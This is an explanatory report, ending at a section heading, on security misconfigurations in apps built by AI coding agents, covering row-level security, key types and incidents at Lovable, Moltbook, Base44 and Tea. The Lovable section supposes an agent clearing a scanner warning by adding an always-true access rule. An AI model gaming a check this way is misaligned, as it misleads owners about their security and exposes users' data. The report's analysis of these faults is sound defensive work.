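# Security misconfigurations introduced by AI coding agents in authentication and data access

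## How an app decides who may read its data

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code in many steps to reach a goal that a person has described in ordinary language. Professional programmers use agents alongside their other tools. People who cannot program mostly use them through an app builder, an online service such as Lovable, Replit or Base44, where the agent makes an app from the user's description and publishes it on the web. Vibe coding means describing the software one wants and accepting the agent's code after reading little or none of it. The products can be substantial. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026, and its founder had announced that AI wrote all of its code, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz.

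Many apps built this way have gone live with a database that strangers could read, and sometimes change. A security misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up software that otherwise works as its makers intended, such as a protection left off, a permission that is too broad, or a powerful key stored where anyone can find it.

### Browser code and the hosted backend

In the older design of a web app, which is still common, the page in the visitor's browser sends requests to a program on a server. Only that program holds the database password, and its code decides which requests to honour. Much vibe-coded software omits this program and uses a hosted backend, a rented database and login service such as Supabase or Google's Firebase, which code in the browser can query directly. Supabase gives each customer a database running PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system, with a ready-made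 web interface called the Data API. Supabase's *Securing your data* describes the Data API as the usual choice for apps that run in the browser. It is convenient because the page can read and write a new table immediately, without the developer having to write a server program.

Removing the server program also removes its checks. Users control everything in their browsers, so they can read the page's code, alter it, or send the backend requests that the page would never send. If the app needs to keep one user's data private from another, the database has to enforce that.

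### Logins and keys

Authentication establishes who a user is, for example through a login, while authorization determines what that user, or an unidentified visitor, may read or change. Even a perfect login page therefore doesn't determine who can read which data. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of an app where regular users and administrators all log in successfully, but only administrators may perform certain actions.

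Hosted backends also use an API key, a string of characters sent with every request. According to Supabase's *API keys*, the key identifies the software making the request, such as a web page or a server, while the login identifies the person, if anyone has signed in. Supabase uses both to assign the request a database role, which is a named set of permissions. A request with the public key gets the role "anon" if no one has signed in and "authenticated" if someone has. A request with a secret key gets "service_role", which has full access to the data and bypasses every row-by-row rule in the database.

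A public key in the page's code is not in itself a leak. The browser has to send the key, so any visitor can retrieve it, and Supabase designed its system on that assumption. Supabase calls this the publishable key and compares it to a key taped to the front door that opens only the lobby. Older projects have an "anon key" that does the same job, and a "service_role key" in place of the newer secret keys. Supabase is retiring both older types by the end of 2026. Firebase likewise tells developers that its keys may appear in code, because a separate set of Security Rules controls which users can reach the data.

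This safety depends on the database's own row rules, though. Expo, which makes tools for building mobile apps, says in its Supabase instructions that anyone with the project's address and public key can query the database, so the data's privacy rests on those rules. Moltbook lacked them. Wiz's researchers found the public key in the site's code, noted that this did not by itself indicate a failure, and then found that the key gave access to the entire production database. A report that a scanner "found an API key" in an app is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of key it was.

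A secret key belongs on servers that the app's owner controls. If it leaks, it exposes all of the project's data, no matter how carefully the rules were written.

### Private notes and three visitors

A small app for private notes might have a database with one table, where each row holds the text of a note and, in an owner column, the ID of the user who wrote it. If the table holds two notes by user A and one by user B, the app should show each user only their own notes and show an anonymous visitor nothing.

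PostgreSQL applies two checks before it returns a row. A grant determines whether a role may use the table. Row-level security (RLS) then determines which rows that role may read or write, using access rules, called policies, that the developer attaches to the table. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, new tables in the standard location on existing Supabase projects automatically carry grants for all three roles, a default that the company is changing in 2026. The example assumes those grants, so RLS alone determines which rows each role can access. All the requests use the public key.

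| State of the notes table | Anonymous visitor can read | User A can read | User B can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | All three notes | All three notes | All three notes |
| RLS on, no access rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RLS on, rule allows everyone | All three notes | All three notes | All three notes |
| RLS on, rule compares owner with current user | Nothing | A's two notes | B's one note |

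With RLS off, access depends only on the grant, which every role has. The same grants normally cover writing, so a stranger could also rewrite or delete the notes. An agent can create a table in this state without doing anything unusual. Supabase switches RLS on for tables that a person creates in its dashboard, but a table created with SQL, the database's command language, or through another tool needs an explicit command. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, a Russian news report on exposed Supabase databases, that tables made by AI agents and outside tools may miss the dashboard's protection.

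Switching RLS on without writing a rule has the opposite effect. No row is visible and none can be changed, which PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* calls default-deny. No data leaks, but the app appears broken. User A has written two notes but sees an empty page, usually without an error message, because the query leaves out rows that the rules exclude. The agent can bring the notes back by writing a rule that compares the owner with the current user, by writing a rule that allows everyone, or by turning RLS off again. All three repairs look equally successful on A's screen.

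The rule that allows everyone has a condition that is always true. For the operations it covers, the result is the same as with RLS off. A check that looks only at whether RLS is on will pass this table, even if it also looks for the presence of a rule. A tool cannot treat every such rule as a fault, because some tables are meant to be public. Supabase's *Row Level Security* uses this condition for a table of announcements. Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the table holds and who the app is for, which the database settings do not record.

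A developer can also attach the always-true condition to signed-in users only. An anonymous visitor then can't read any notes, but A and B can each read all three. If anyone can open an account, anyone can read the notes by signing up.

The owner rule works like a filter that PostgreSQL adds to every query. If A's browser requests all notes, the database returns only those whose owner ID equals A's ID. An anonymous visitor has no ID, which the database represents as "null". A comparison with null is never true, and PostgreSQL returns only rows for which the condition is true, so the visitor gets no notes. Supabase still recommends that developers explicitly require users to be signed in, to make the intention clear.

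A correct rule can still fail to protect the notes. When several ordinary rules apply to the same request, PostgreSQL combines them with "or", so a row is visible if any one of them allows it. Suppose an agent first wrote the rule that allows everyone, was then told to make the notes private, and added the owner rule without deleting the old one. Everyone could still read all three notes, and a reviewer skimming the list might see the correct rule and miss the old one. A view, which is a saved query that other code can use like a table, can also bypass the rule because it runs with its creator's privileges by default. A "recent notes" view over the protected table could return every user's notes unless the developer sets it to apply that table's rules.

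An app needs separate rules for writing data, because blocking reads does not block writes. Supabase advises separate rules for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. A rule for changes has two conditions, one on the existing row and one on the row after the change. The second stops user A from reassigning a note to user B. After Moltbook's maintainers blocked reading of the sensitive tables, Wiz's researchers could still alter posts on the live site until a further fix.

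### Four faults that a trial run does not reveal

The public evidence on AI-built apps concerns four faults: no login, missing or overly broad access rules, secret keys in browser code or repositories, and checks made only in the browser. Much of this falls under broken access control, the class of faults in which authorization checks are missing or incomplete, or can be bypassed. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses records it as category A01 in OWASP's 2025 list of the main web security risks (*OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*).

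Anyone who has the address of an app with no login can open it. The builder can see that there is no login screen, but the notes app still saves notes and shows them the next day, and the builder may well assume that an address nobody else has received is private. Without a login there is also no current user for the database's owner rule to compare with the owner column, so the rules can only admit every visitor or none.

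Missing and overly broad access rules are invisible for a different reason. The notes page normally requests only the signed-in user's notes, so user A sees the same two notes whether RLS is off, the rule allows everyone, or the owner rule is in place. (Even if the page requested all the notes, a builder with the only account would see nothing wrong until a second user joined.) Of the four states in the table, only RLS without a rule looks wrong to A, and it leaks nothing, so a builder who checks only the screen will miss the mistakes that expose data.

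A rule can also be too broad in less obvious ways than "allow everyone". Suppose moderators of the notes app may read all notes, and the rule checks for a moderator flag in the user's profile data. Supabase stores some profile data that users can edit and some that they cannot. If the agent uses the editable kind for the flag, any user can become a moderator. Testing the app as a moderator and as an ordinary user would not reveal the problem, because both get the correct access unless a user edits the flag.

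A small mistake can put a secret key in browser code. Several web frameworks copy a setting into the page's code if its name begins with a certain prefix, so one wrong name in a settings file can publish the key. The app may then run more smoothly than before, because no access rule blocks its requests. Supabase's newer secret keys prevent part of this problem because they do not work from a browser, so the mistake makes the app fail. The older service_role keys lack that check, and a leaked newer key still works from other tools. A secret key left in a repository, which stores an app's source code and its history, does not affect the running app, so clicking through the app's pages will not reveal it.

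The remaining fault is to check access only in the browser. The page of the notes app might redirect anyone who has not signed in to a login screen, or fetch every note and display only those that belong to the current user. Both checks run on the visitor's machine, and MITRE's *CWE-602*, the catalogue's entry for this weakness, rates such checks as easy to bypass. If the database returns the notes to anyone who requests them, the login screen stops only people who use the page as intended. Even a fairly careful builder can sign out, see the login screen, and reasonably conclude that the notes are safe.

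A trial run tests only the requests that the page makes for an intended user, whereas authorization must also handle requests that the page never makes. Antipov concludes that an agent can create the tables, connect the data interface and get the app working without setting restrictions for each role. An agent that tests its own work by loading the page and using the features won't notice that these restrictions are missing, just as a human builder wouldn't.

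Inspecting the database directly may not help either. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from RLS and always exempts its most privileged accounts, so anyone using such an account sees all three notes in all four states. A useful test has to attempt access as a user who should be denied it. Supabase recommends testing each operation against the database as a signed-out visitor and as a signed-in user who does not own the row. It also warns that the absence of an error proves little. When the rule filters out user A's note, user B's attempt to change it matches zero rows and raises no error, so the test has to check afterward that the note is unchanged.

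## Published incidents and who caused the fault

Outsiders found the fault in nearly all the published cases, as expected, since these mistakes don't show when a builder tries out the app. The reports tend to describe at length what a stranger could read but explain the cause in only a sentence or two. The cause matters more for judging coding agents. An agent may have left out an access rule, but the app-building platform may also have had a vulnerability, or a user may have left an app on a public setting. The press and commentators have attributed all of these to vibe coding, probably wrongly in at least one case.

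### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

The most cited case began on 20 March 2025 with Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned a LinkedIn profile into a personal website. Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival app builder Replit, found that he could retrieve the site's whole user table, including about 500 people's email addresses. Palmer recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he first blamed an exposed API key, then realised that it was only the public key and that the cause was missing RLS. He raised the issue on X, where Lovable denied there was a problem. By his account, the company then deleted its posts and took down the site, which later came back with a $2 charge.

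The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, checked all 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase. They could get the list because the showcase's own database also lacked RLS. Their script opened each app's home page and tested whether the services behind it would return more data than the page had requested. In 170 apps (10.3%), at least one service did. The script counted 303 such endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests). The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys for other services.

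The count of 303 could be too low, because the script looked only at home pages and never signed in. It could also be too high as a count of missing access rules, because Palmer describes no step for excluding tables that their owners meant to be public. Three of the six example endpoints he printed are functions, rather than tables, that return a key or token for Google Maps, Gemini or eBay. Giving strangers a key is a serious fault, but an access rule on a table wouldn't necessarily fix it, so the 303 probably include more than one kind of mistake.

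Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received Palmer's email, but he heard nothing more. On 14 April an engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir posted that he had "hacked" several sites from Lovable's recommendation page. The engineer found personal debts, home addresses and API keys in 47 minutes, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor. Palmer's side then sent Lovable and Supabase a formal notice and gave them 45 days before publication.

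Ten days later Lovable released version 2.0, which scanned apps for security problems before they went live. Palmer objected that the scan tested only whether access rules existed. In his technical notice, *CVE-2025-48757*, he concedes that the scan helps owners find tables without row-level security but warns that it doesn't establish whether the rules are sufficient. An agent asked to clear the scanner's warning could do so by adding a rule that admits everyone, and the owner would then see no warning even though anyone could access the table.

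The repair to Linkable was only partial. When Palmer tested the site again on 24 May, RLS seemed to work for signed-in users, but visitors who hadn't signed in could read everything and write to the database. He added a record marked as paid without going through Stripe, the site's payment service. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee was actively maintaining the site at the time, so the mistake can't simply be blamed on a customer who knew nothing about databases.

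Palmer's employer, Replit, competes with Lovable for the same customers. His public statement mentions Replit only in the appended emails. In the first, he introduces himself as working in developer relations there, and the formal notice lists Replit as the reporting organisation. Albergotti also identifies him as a competitor's employee. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly used the findings against Lovable, and Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, replied on X that Replit had copied a smaller rival and was now bashing it. This rivalry does not make the fault doubtful, because the Palantir engineer found it independently and Lovable acknowledged that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. However, the rate of one app in ten comes only from Palmer and Low, and the claim that the fault belonged to Lovable rather than to its customers suited their employer.

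### The dispute in the CVE record

CVE is a public catalogue that assigns a number to each known software vulnerability. CVE-2025-48757 appeared in it on 30 May 2025, a day after Palmer published, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the full record, lists the factors behind the score. An attacker needs no account and no help from a user, the attack is easy, and the loss of confidentiality is high. The score measures the fault's severity in an affected app, not the number of apps affected.

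Palmer's notice cites the Palantir engineer's post as evidence that people were actively exploiting the fault. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded only a proof of concept, though it judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

Lovable disputes the entry, and the record includes its reply that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, includes the same note in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). At the start of December 2026, the security company Intruder still tagged the entry as "disputed" on its tracking page, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025).

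Lovable's position has some merit, because at the time customers connected their own Supabase databases, which Lovable did not run. Albergotti, who is otherwise critical of the company, writes that an app builder could reasonably decline responsibility for what people make with it, since liability on the web has fallen on the services people run and not on the tools used to build them. The entry is also an awkward fit for the CVE system, because a CVE normally identifies versions of a product that the supplier can patch. This fault was in many separate databases, and a new version of Lovable would not by itself have repaired the apps already online. Palmer lists no fixed version in the notice and tells owners to review their rules table by table.

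However, Lovable's position was hard to reconcile with what it had told those customers. In April 2025 it wrote on X that sites made with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". It suggested a human security review for sensitive data in the same thread, but a customer who believed the guarantee had little reason to arrange one. Masad argued that nobody can expect novices to audit low-level security settings, so a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose data by accident. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is a good one because the customers Lovable holds responsible are usually the people least able to see the fault.

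Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, blamed the design. In his view, Lovable had chosen an architecture that left the agent with a hard problem, because users connect directly to the database. He told Albergotti that this can work, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low". The best practice, he said, is to keep users away from the database and have the application fetch only what each of them may see. He acknowledged that this approach can take a lot of computing power. When he was chief security officer at Facebook, working out who could see which data used more computing power than anything else.

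Nobody has published the instructions or change history for any of these 170 apps, so we can only infer whether an agent wrote the faulty part. Palmer hypothesized in the first email that many users did not understand RLS, and that Lovable's product created insecure calls when they connected a database without configuring it. The formal notice went a little further, saying that generated projects might have lax rules by default unless the user asked for stricter ones. The best evidence is that many different people ended up with the same omission, which points to a shared source.

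Lovable's agent is the obvious suspect for the fault, but there are other possible causes, including Supabase's default for tables created by command. Lovable also controlled the agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, standing instructions and checks. If the harness had no instructions about access rules and counted a loaded page as success, even a capable model might have left the table open. Whether the model or the harness was at fault hardly matters to a customer, since Lovable supplied both, but it matters a good deal when assessing whether agents have security judgment, meaning the ability to recognize and meet an unstated security requirement. The scan can't show which of the two was responsible.

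### A reversed login check

The same dispute arose again over a teaching app from early 2026 that Lovable hosted and showcased. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in the app, six of them critical. *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026) reports that the app exposed 18,697 user records, including those of students at US universities and schools, and that 870 people had their complete personal information exposed. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the app used Supabase for logins and storage and had drawn more than 100,000 views.

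One of the flaws was a reversed login check that blocked legitimate users and admitted strangers. A person or a coding agent has to write a reversed condition, whereas a missing access rule can come from a default that nobody changed. A reversed check should also be easier to notice, since it would block a signed-in tester, so perhaps nobody tested the affected function while signed in before the app went live.

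Press accounts attribute the reversed check to AI. Lovable replied that the project also contained code its product had not generated, that Lovable did not host the vulnerable database, and that users are responsible for addressing security problems before they publish. Since nobody has released the app's history, outsiders can't tell which code came from Lovable's agent. The headline of TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* refers to malware, but Khan reported vulnerabilities. The article also cites the figure of 170 out of 1,645 alongside his findings, though that count was almost a year old by then.

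### Moltbook

The attribution to AI is firmer for Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, because it comes from the site's founder. Matt Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and that AI had built it from his idea of the architecture. He had no obvious reason to invent this, and he wrote it while the site was a success, before the public learned that its database was open.

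Because of the missing rules, anyone could reach the database's roughly 4.75 million records. Wiz found 1.5 million API tokens among them, which agents used to identify themselves to the site, so a stranger could have taken over any account and posted in its name. Wiz also found 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys, which put accounts on those services at risk too. People had shared these credentials assuming the messages were private.

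Reports differ slightly on how many email addresses were exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000. Wiz's breakdown gives more than 35,000, drawn from one table of more than 17,000 account owners and another of 29,631 addresses from people who had signed up for a forthcoming product. The total is lower than the two tables combined, presumably because many of the owners' records held no address. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, or about 88 for each of the 17,000 owners. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said there was no way to verify whether a post was written by an agent or a person posing as one.

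The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the fault separately from Wiz, and the news site 404 Media verified that the agents' keys were accessible, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. The evidence for the exposure therefore doesn't come only from Wiz, which sells security products.

Moltbook's maintainer responded quickly, but the repair went table by table. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026:

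| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | It secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still alter posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks unauthorised writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the 29,631 addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

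The repair took just under three hours. Wiz traces the fault to "a single Supabase configuration setting", which is a fair description of row-level security (RLS) but makes the repair sound simpler than it was, because PostgreSQL keeps that setting separately for every table. Each round of fixes seems to have closed what someone had just pointed out. Without Wiz's feedback, the maintainer might well have stopped after the first or second fix, which would have removed the worst of the leak but left the posts open to anyone.

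The whole database lacked row-level security (RLS). The dashboard turns RLS on by default for new tables, so its absence suggests that code created the tables by running commands instead. That fits Schlicht's account, though a person could also have run such commands or turned RLS off.

His post doesn't give enough detail to judge the agent. He doesn't name the model, quote any instructions, or say whether the agent ever suggested access rules or warned that they were missing. The database would have been the same whether the agent raised the issue and got no answer or never considered it. Wiz concludes more broadly that AI tools don't yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf. That may have been true in early 2026, but one site isn't enough evidence to establish it.

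### Base44 and a fault that customers could not have made

Base44 is an app builder, recently bought by the website company Wix at the time, that companies used for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel work. In July 2025 Wiz found that an outsider could register for a customer's private app using only the app's identifier, which anyone who opened the app's address could see. When creating an account, Base44 did not check whether the app accepted new users. The outsider could then confirm the account by email and log in, even if the customer required single sign-on, which restricts an app to people with a company account.

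Base44's authentication verified that the outsider controlled an email address, but Base44 failed at the earlier step of deciding who was entitled to an account. No customer's agent had written that step, and no customer could have corrected it, because every app on the service shared it. Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July and had verified the fix by the following day, and customers did not have to do anything. Wix said it had found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Wiz published its report on 29 July.

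Base44 fixed every affected app with one change to its own servers, which indicates that the fault lay in shared infrastructure. After CVE-2025-48757, by contrast, each owner had to correct a separate database. A flaw in shared infrastructure can expose more apps at once than any one agent's mistake, but the company can fix it in a day. Wiz presents no evidence on whether Base44's engineers used AI to write the registration system.

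In its Moltbook report, Wiz says vibe coding can lead to dangerous oversights and calls the earlier Base44 flaw a similar case. The two flaws let strangers do similar things, but only Moltbook is evidence of what a coding agent does when it sets up an app.

### Lovable's public projects

In April 2026, someone posting on X as @weezerOSINT reported a fault in Lovable's own platform. The poster said anyone with a free account could read other customers' source code, database credentials, customer data and chats with the agent. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, wrote that the poster's screenshots appeared to confirm this.

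Lovable first said that it had not suffered a data breach, that it had only failed to document what a "public" project was, and that the code of public projects was intentionally visible. Later the same day it apologised and gave a fuller account. Public projects originally exposed both their code and their chat, an approach modelled on the code-hosting site GitHub, and users on the free plan could only create public projects until May 2025. Lovable acknowledged that many of them had reasonably thought "public" referred only to the finished app. The company made new projects private by default in December 2025 and also closed off the chats of existing public ones. In February 2026, its engineers accidentally exposed those chats again while unifying permissions on its servers.

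Outsiders had reported the visible chats through HackerOne, a company that receives vulnerability reports for other organizations. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports because they believed the chats were meant to be visible. Lovable had defined "public" vaguely, which misled first its users and then the reviewers.

The researcher, @weezerOSINT, gave a different version of events. The technology news site The Stack quoted them as saying that the fault was first reported on 3 March, and that Lovable responded by checking ownership on new projects but left every older one open for 48 days. In a test with two projects by the same developer, Lovable's servers refused access to the one from April 2026 but returned the full source code of the older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. The fault is a familiar kind of broken access control, in which a server checks that someone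 has logged in but not whether the requested item belongs to them.

Lovable spoke only of public projects, while the researcher maintained that the flaw exposed projects whether or not their owners had marked them private. NewMaxx (2026), in *Lovable BOLA Exposure, What to Rotate Before You Wait for a Bulletin*, treats the researcher's claim as unconfirmed and is similarly cautious about how many projects the flaw affected. The researcher had demonstrated access to at least one live administration panel, with real Supabase credentials and personal data belonging to the app's users. If private projects were also exposed, Lovable's explanation about the meaning of "public" missed the main fault. Otherwise, some of the exposure resulted from projects being set to public, although for a long time free users could not choose another setting.

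Either way, the permission failure was Lovable's, but a second mistake made it worse. The researcher found Supabase credentials written directly into a project's source code, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. NewMaxx identifies the service_role key as the dangerous kind. An agent may have put such a key in the code, or a user may have pasted it into the chat and asked for a working connection. Lovable's fault let strangers read the code, and the key in that code exposed customer data as well.

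Incident registers do not necessarily separate faults introduced by AI agents from those made by human engineers. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, counts the case as an AI incident because Lovable is an AI app-building platform. By that reasoning, any security hole in Lovable's servers would qualify, including one that human engineers introduced without any help from AI. A count of such entries would therefore be a very poor measure of how well agents write code.

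### Tea and Enrichlead

Tea, an app on which women share notes about potential dates, leaked about 72,000 images in July 2025. The company said that 13,000 were selfies or photo identification submitted to verify accounts, and 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages (Fortune, 2025). The images were in an old, unprotected Firebase storage area. Many of the photos contained location data, and people soon circulated maps of Tea's users. Of the cases described here, this one has the clearest evidence that hostile outsiders took and spread the data.

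The software developer Simon Willison argued in *Official statement from Tea* that the many commentators who blamed vibe coding for Tea's exposure of identity photos were wrong. Tea dated the exposed material to before 24 February 2024, when AI tools could not yet build a system of this kind. The term "vibe coding" appeared a year later. The cutoff date comes from Tea, but the company gained nothing obvious by admitting that it had left identity photos in an old store for well over a year.

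Willison's argument covers only the first leak. On 28 July he added that 404 Media had confirmed a second, with more than a million direct messages, some from that same week. The age of the data therefore no longer rules out an agent, but it doesn't implicate one either, because recent messages can pass through an old system. Two weeks later, the allegation still appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025), an analysis of the legal claims that followed. Based on what is public, Tea is a case of ordinary human neglect, and companies were leaving databases and storage open long before coding agents existed.

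Enrichlead, a service for finding sales leads, appears in many lists of vibe coding failures, though the evidence for it is much weaker. In March 2025 a vibe coder posted "Guys, I'm under attack" and said that he was not technical and was slow to work out what was happening. Albergotti quotes the post without naming the poster. eChai Ventures' *AI coding*, a reading list for startup founders, connects the post to Enrichlead. Indie Hackers, a site for people who run small online businesses, reports that Enrichlead's founder, Leo, had API keys in his code where users could easily get them.

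The Enrichlead incident would be a clear example of a secret key in the wrong place, but the only sources are the founder's posts and other people's retellings. They include no count of affected users and no independent technical examination, and the Indie Hackers article says only that the product "seems" to offer an interface for other developers. The incident can illustrate the fault, but it shouldn't count as evidence of how agents behave.

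### Sorting the cases by cause

A public setting can expose an app even when the agent and the platform both work as intended. The security company Red Access told reporters that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and the web host Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios verified some of the exposed apps and reported in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The larger number is a poor measure of faults, because most people who publish a web page want others to see it. The 5,000 are more worrying, since many seem to be internal tools that employees put online without their company's knowledge.

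With that addition, the cases sort roughly as follows. Enrichlead is absent because its evidence is too thin.

| Case | Most likely cause | Who had to make the repair | Evidence that an agent wrote the faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 Lovable apps, March 2025 | Agent's code, with the defaults around it | Each app's owner | Inference from the same omission in many apps |
| Teaching app, early 2026 | App code of disputed origin | The app's owner | Press accounts say so; Lovable says some code was not its own |
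| Moltbook, January 2026 | Agent's code | The site's maintainer | The founder's statement that AI wrote everything |
| Base44 login, July 2025 | Platform | Base44 | None |
| Lovable projects, April 2026 | Platform | Lovable | None for the permission fault; unknown for the keys in the source code |
| Apps found by Red Access, 2026 | User's setting, often a default | The user | Does not apply |
| Tea, first leak, July 2025 | The company's own older storage | Tea | None, and the dates speak against it |

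The least reliable distinction in this scheme is between faults caused by the platform and faults caused by the user. When Wiz examined Base44, the default option let anyone sign up for an app, and so did one of the two options labelled "private". A user who chose that "private" option had tried to restrict access and failed because the label was misleading. Counting this as the user's setting would be technically correct but unfair. A default that most people never change is in practice the platform's decision, and the platform can change it for everyone.

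The line between agent and platform is also blurred on app builders, because the company chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. The security researcher Suiche describes responsibility as spread so thinly that nobody holds it, because the AI has no model of who might attack, the founder doesn't read its output, and the app's users don't know what it runs on. This description fits Moltbook fairly well but fits Base44 less well, since one company was clearly responsible for that fault and fixed it within a day.

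Nobody has published a full record of the instructions and the agent's replies for Moltbook, the teaching app or any of the 170 Lovable apps, even though these cases point to an agent. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the agent left a table open because it overlooked the need for an access rule, proposed one that the user declined, or removed one because the page had stopped working. The cause matters because a model that overlooks access rules needs better training or instructions, while a user who dismisses warnings needs a platform that refuses to publish the app.

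These cases also do not show whether agents make such mistakes more often than human programmers do. Tea's storage and Base44's registration system failed without any sign of an agent's involvement, so similar mistakes happen without one. Comparing the rates would require apps of similar size and purpose built by agents and by humans, but an incident report covers one app that somebody happened to examine.

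Published incidents also become outdated. The Lovable count dates from March 2025, and by April 2026 the company was offering a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Posts on X were still repeating the figure of one app in ten in late November 2026, though it describes only the showcase of early 2025. A newer model may write better rules, or it may write the same ones if the harness hasn't changed, and we can't tell which from an old incident.

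Which incidents become public depends partly on where researchers look. Palmer went to Lovable's showcase after one of its sites had leaked data, and Wiz looked at Moltbook because it was getting wide attention in the field. Researchers may never examine an obscure app with an open database. Incident reports also leave out apps whose agents wrote sound rules, so the number of published incidents can rise just because people are publishing more apps, even if newer apps are safer.

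## Scans of live apps

Unlike a collection of incidents, a scan can measure how common a problem is, because it runs the same test on many apps and also counts the ones that pass. Several firms scanned AI-built apps, or the databases behind them, in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of these firms sell security products or checks. Their headline percentages range from about 1% to 98%, mostly because each firm counted something different.

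### Crissy Field's Lovable projects

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, conducted the largest scan of a single app builder with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported the findings on 3 November 2026. The firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from between December 2025 and September 2026. It then examined the 34,545 that store their data in Supabase. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 24,664 sites sent database records to a visitor on the first page load, without a login. On 7,403 of these sites, the records included email addresses, which appeared in 10,560 tables.

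The researchers made further read-only requests with the key that each page already uses. They did not download whole databases and counted only what they retrieved, so the affected databases may hold more. The retrieved data included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum, more than 200,000 chat messages, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

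Some of these are plainly leaks, since nobody means to publish passport numbers. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026), a Spanish news article, presents 24,664 as the number of apps with open databases, but that count would also include sites meant to show database records to visitors who haven't logged in, such as a blog, an events calendar, or a restaurant's page that loads its menu from Supabase. About 71% of the examined sites sent records to such visitors, which isn't surprising, since public sites often exist to show people something from the database.

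The same count misses some of the worst apps. The private notes app with a login screen and row-level security turned off would not be among the 24,664, because its page doesn't request any notes until someone signs in.

Email addresses are a better sign of trouble than records in general, and 7,403 is the figure most worth working with. What share it represents depends on the denominator:

- It is 30% of the 24,664 sites that sent any records. This is the percentage that the firm itself discusses, but it leaves out the 9,881 examined sites that sent nothing.
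- It is 21% of the 34,545 projects that the firm examined, which makes it the fairest description of Lovable projects in the archive that use Supabase.
- It is 4.7% of all 159,041 projects. That treats the 124,496 projects nobody examined as if they were all clean. Some of them surely store no data at all, but others may keep it in a different database.

None of these figures is a leak rate, as Crissy Field says of the 30%. Some of the addresses are public contact details, such as those a sports club might list for its committee, and others are test data that a builder or an agent made up to fill the page. The count also misses some exposed data. A table of passport numbers or private messages isn't counted toward the 7,403 if it has no email column, and neither is a table open only to people who sign up for an account. Someone could estimate the overcount by manually checking a random sample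 of a few hundred of the 7,403 sites and judging whether each owner would want a stranger to have the data.

*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that researchers analysed 159,041 Lovable apps and found about 4,000 leaking passport scans and private messages. This figure matches none of the four counts above. It might be a stricter count of confirmed leaks, which would make it more useful than the others, but it is hard to use without a definition.

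The archive is also an unrepresentative sample, which Crissy Field acknowledges. Common Crawl finds pages largely by following links, so it tends to miss internal tools whose addresses only a few employees know, or apps that somebody briefly tried out and forgot. This could bias the results in either direction, because sites that others link to probably have more content meant for the public but also more real users whose data could leak. The sample's 159,041 apps are about 0.3% of the 50 million projects that Lovable says people have built with its service, according to Backlist's *Lovable says it crossed $500M ARR*, though presumably many of those projects never went live. The way the apps were selected matters more than the small fraction, since a random sample of only 2,000 published apps would be better evidence about Lovable's output than all the apps that a web crawler happened to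 reach.

Crissy Field sells security checks, but it published the two caveats that weaken its headline. It sensibly advises readers to review an app's access rights before putting customer data into it. The firm reasonably withheld the exact faults to avoid giving anyone instructions for exploiting them, saying only that access-control mistakes recur in the apps' database connections. As a result, outsiders can't tell how many apps had no access rules and how many had rules that admitted everyone.

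Lovable told Handelsblatt that the problem affects the whole industry. The other scans partly support this, but Crissy Field examined only Lovable's apps, so its data cannot be used to compare them with apps from other builders. Handelsblatt also wrote that data thieves could have exploited the gap for at least a year, but this is not evidence that anyone did.

### UpGuard and the attribution to AI

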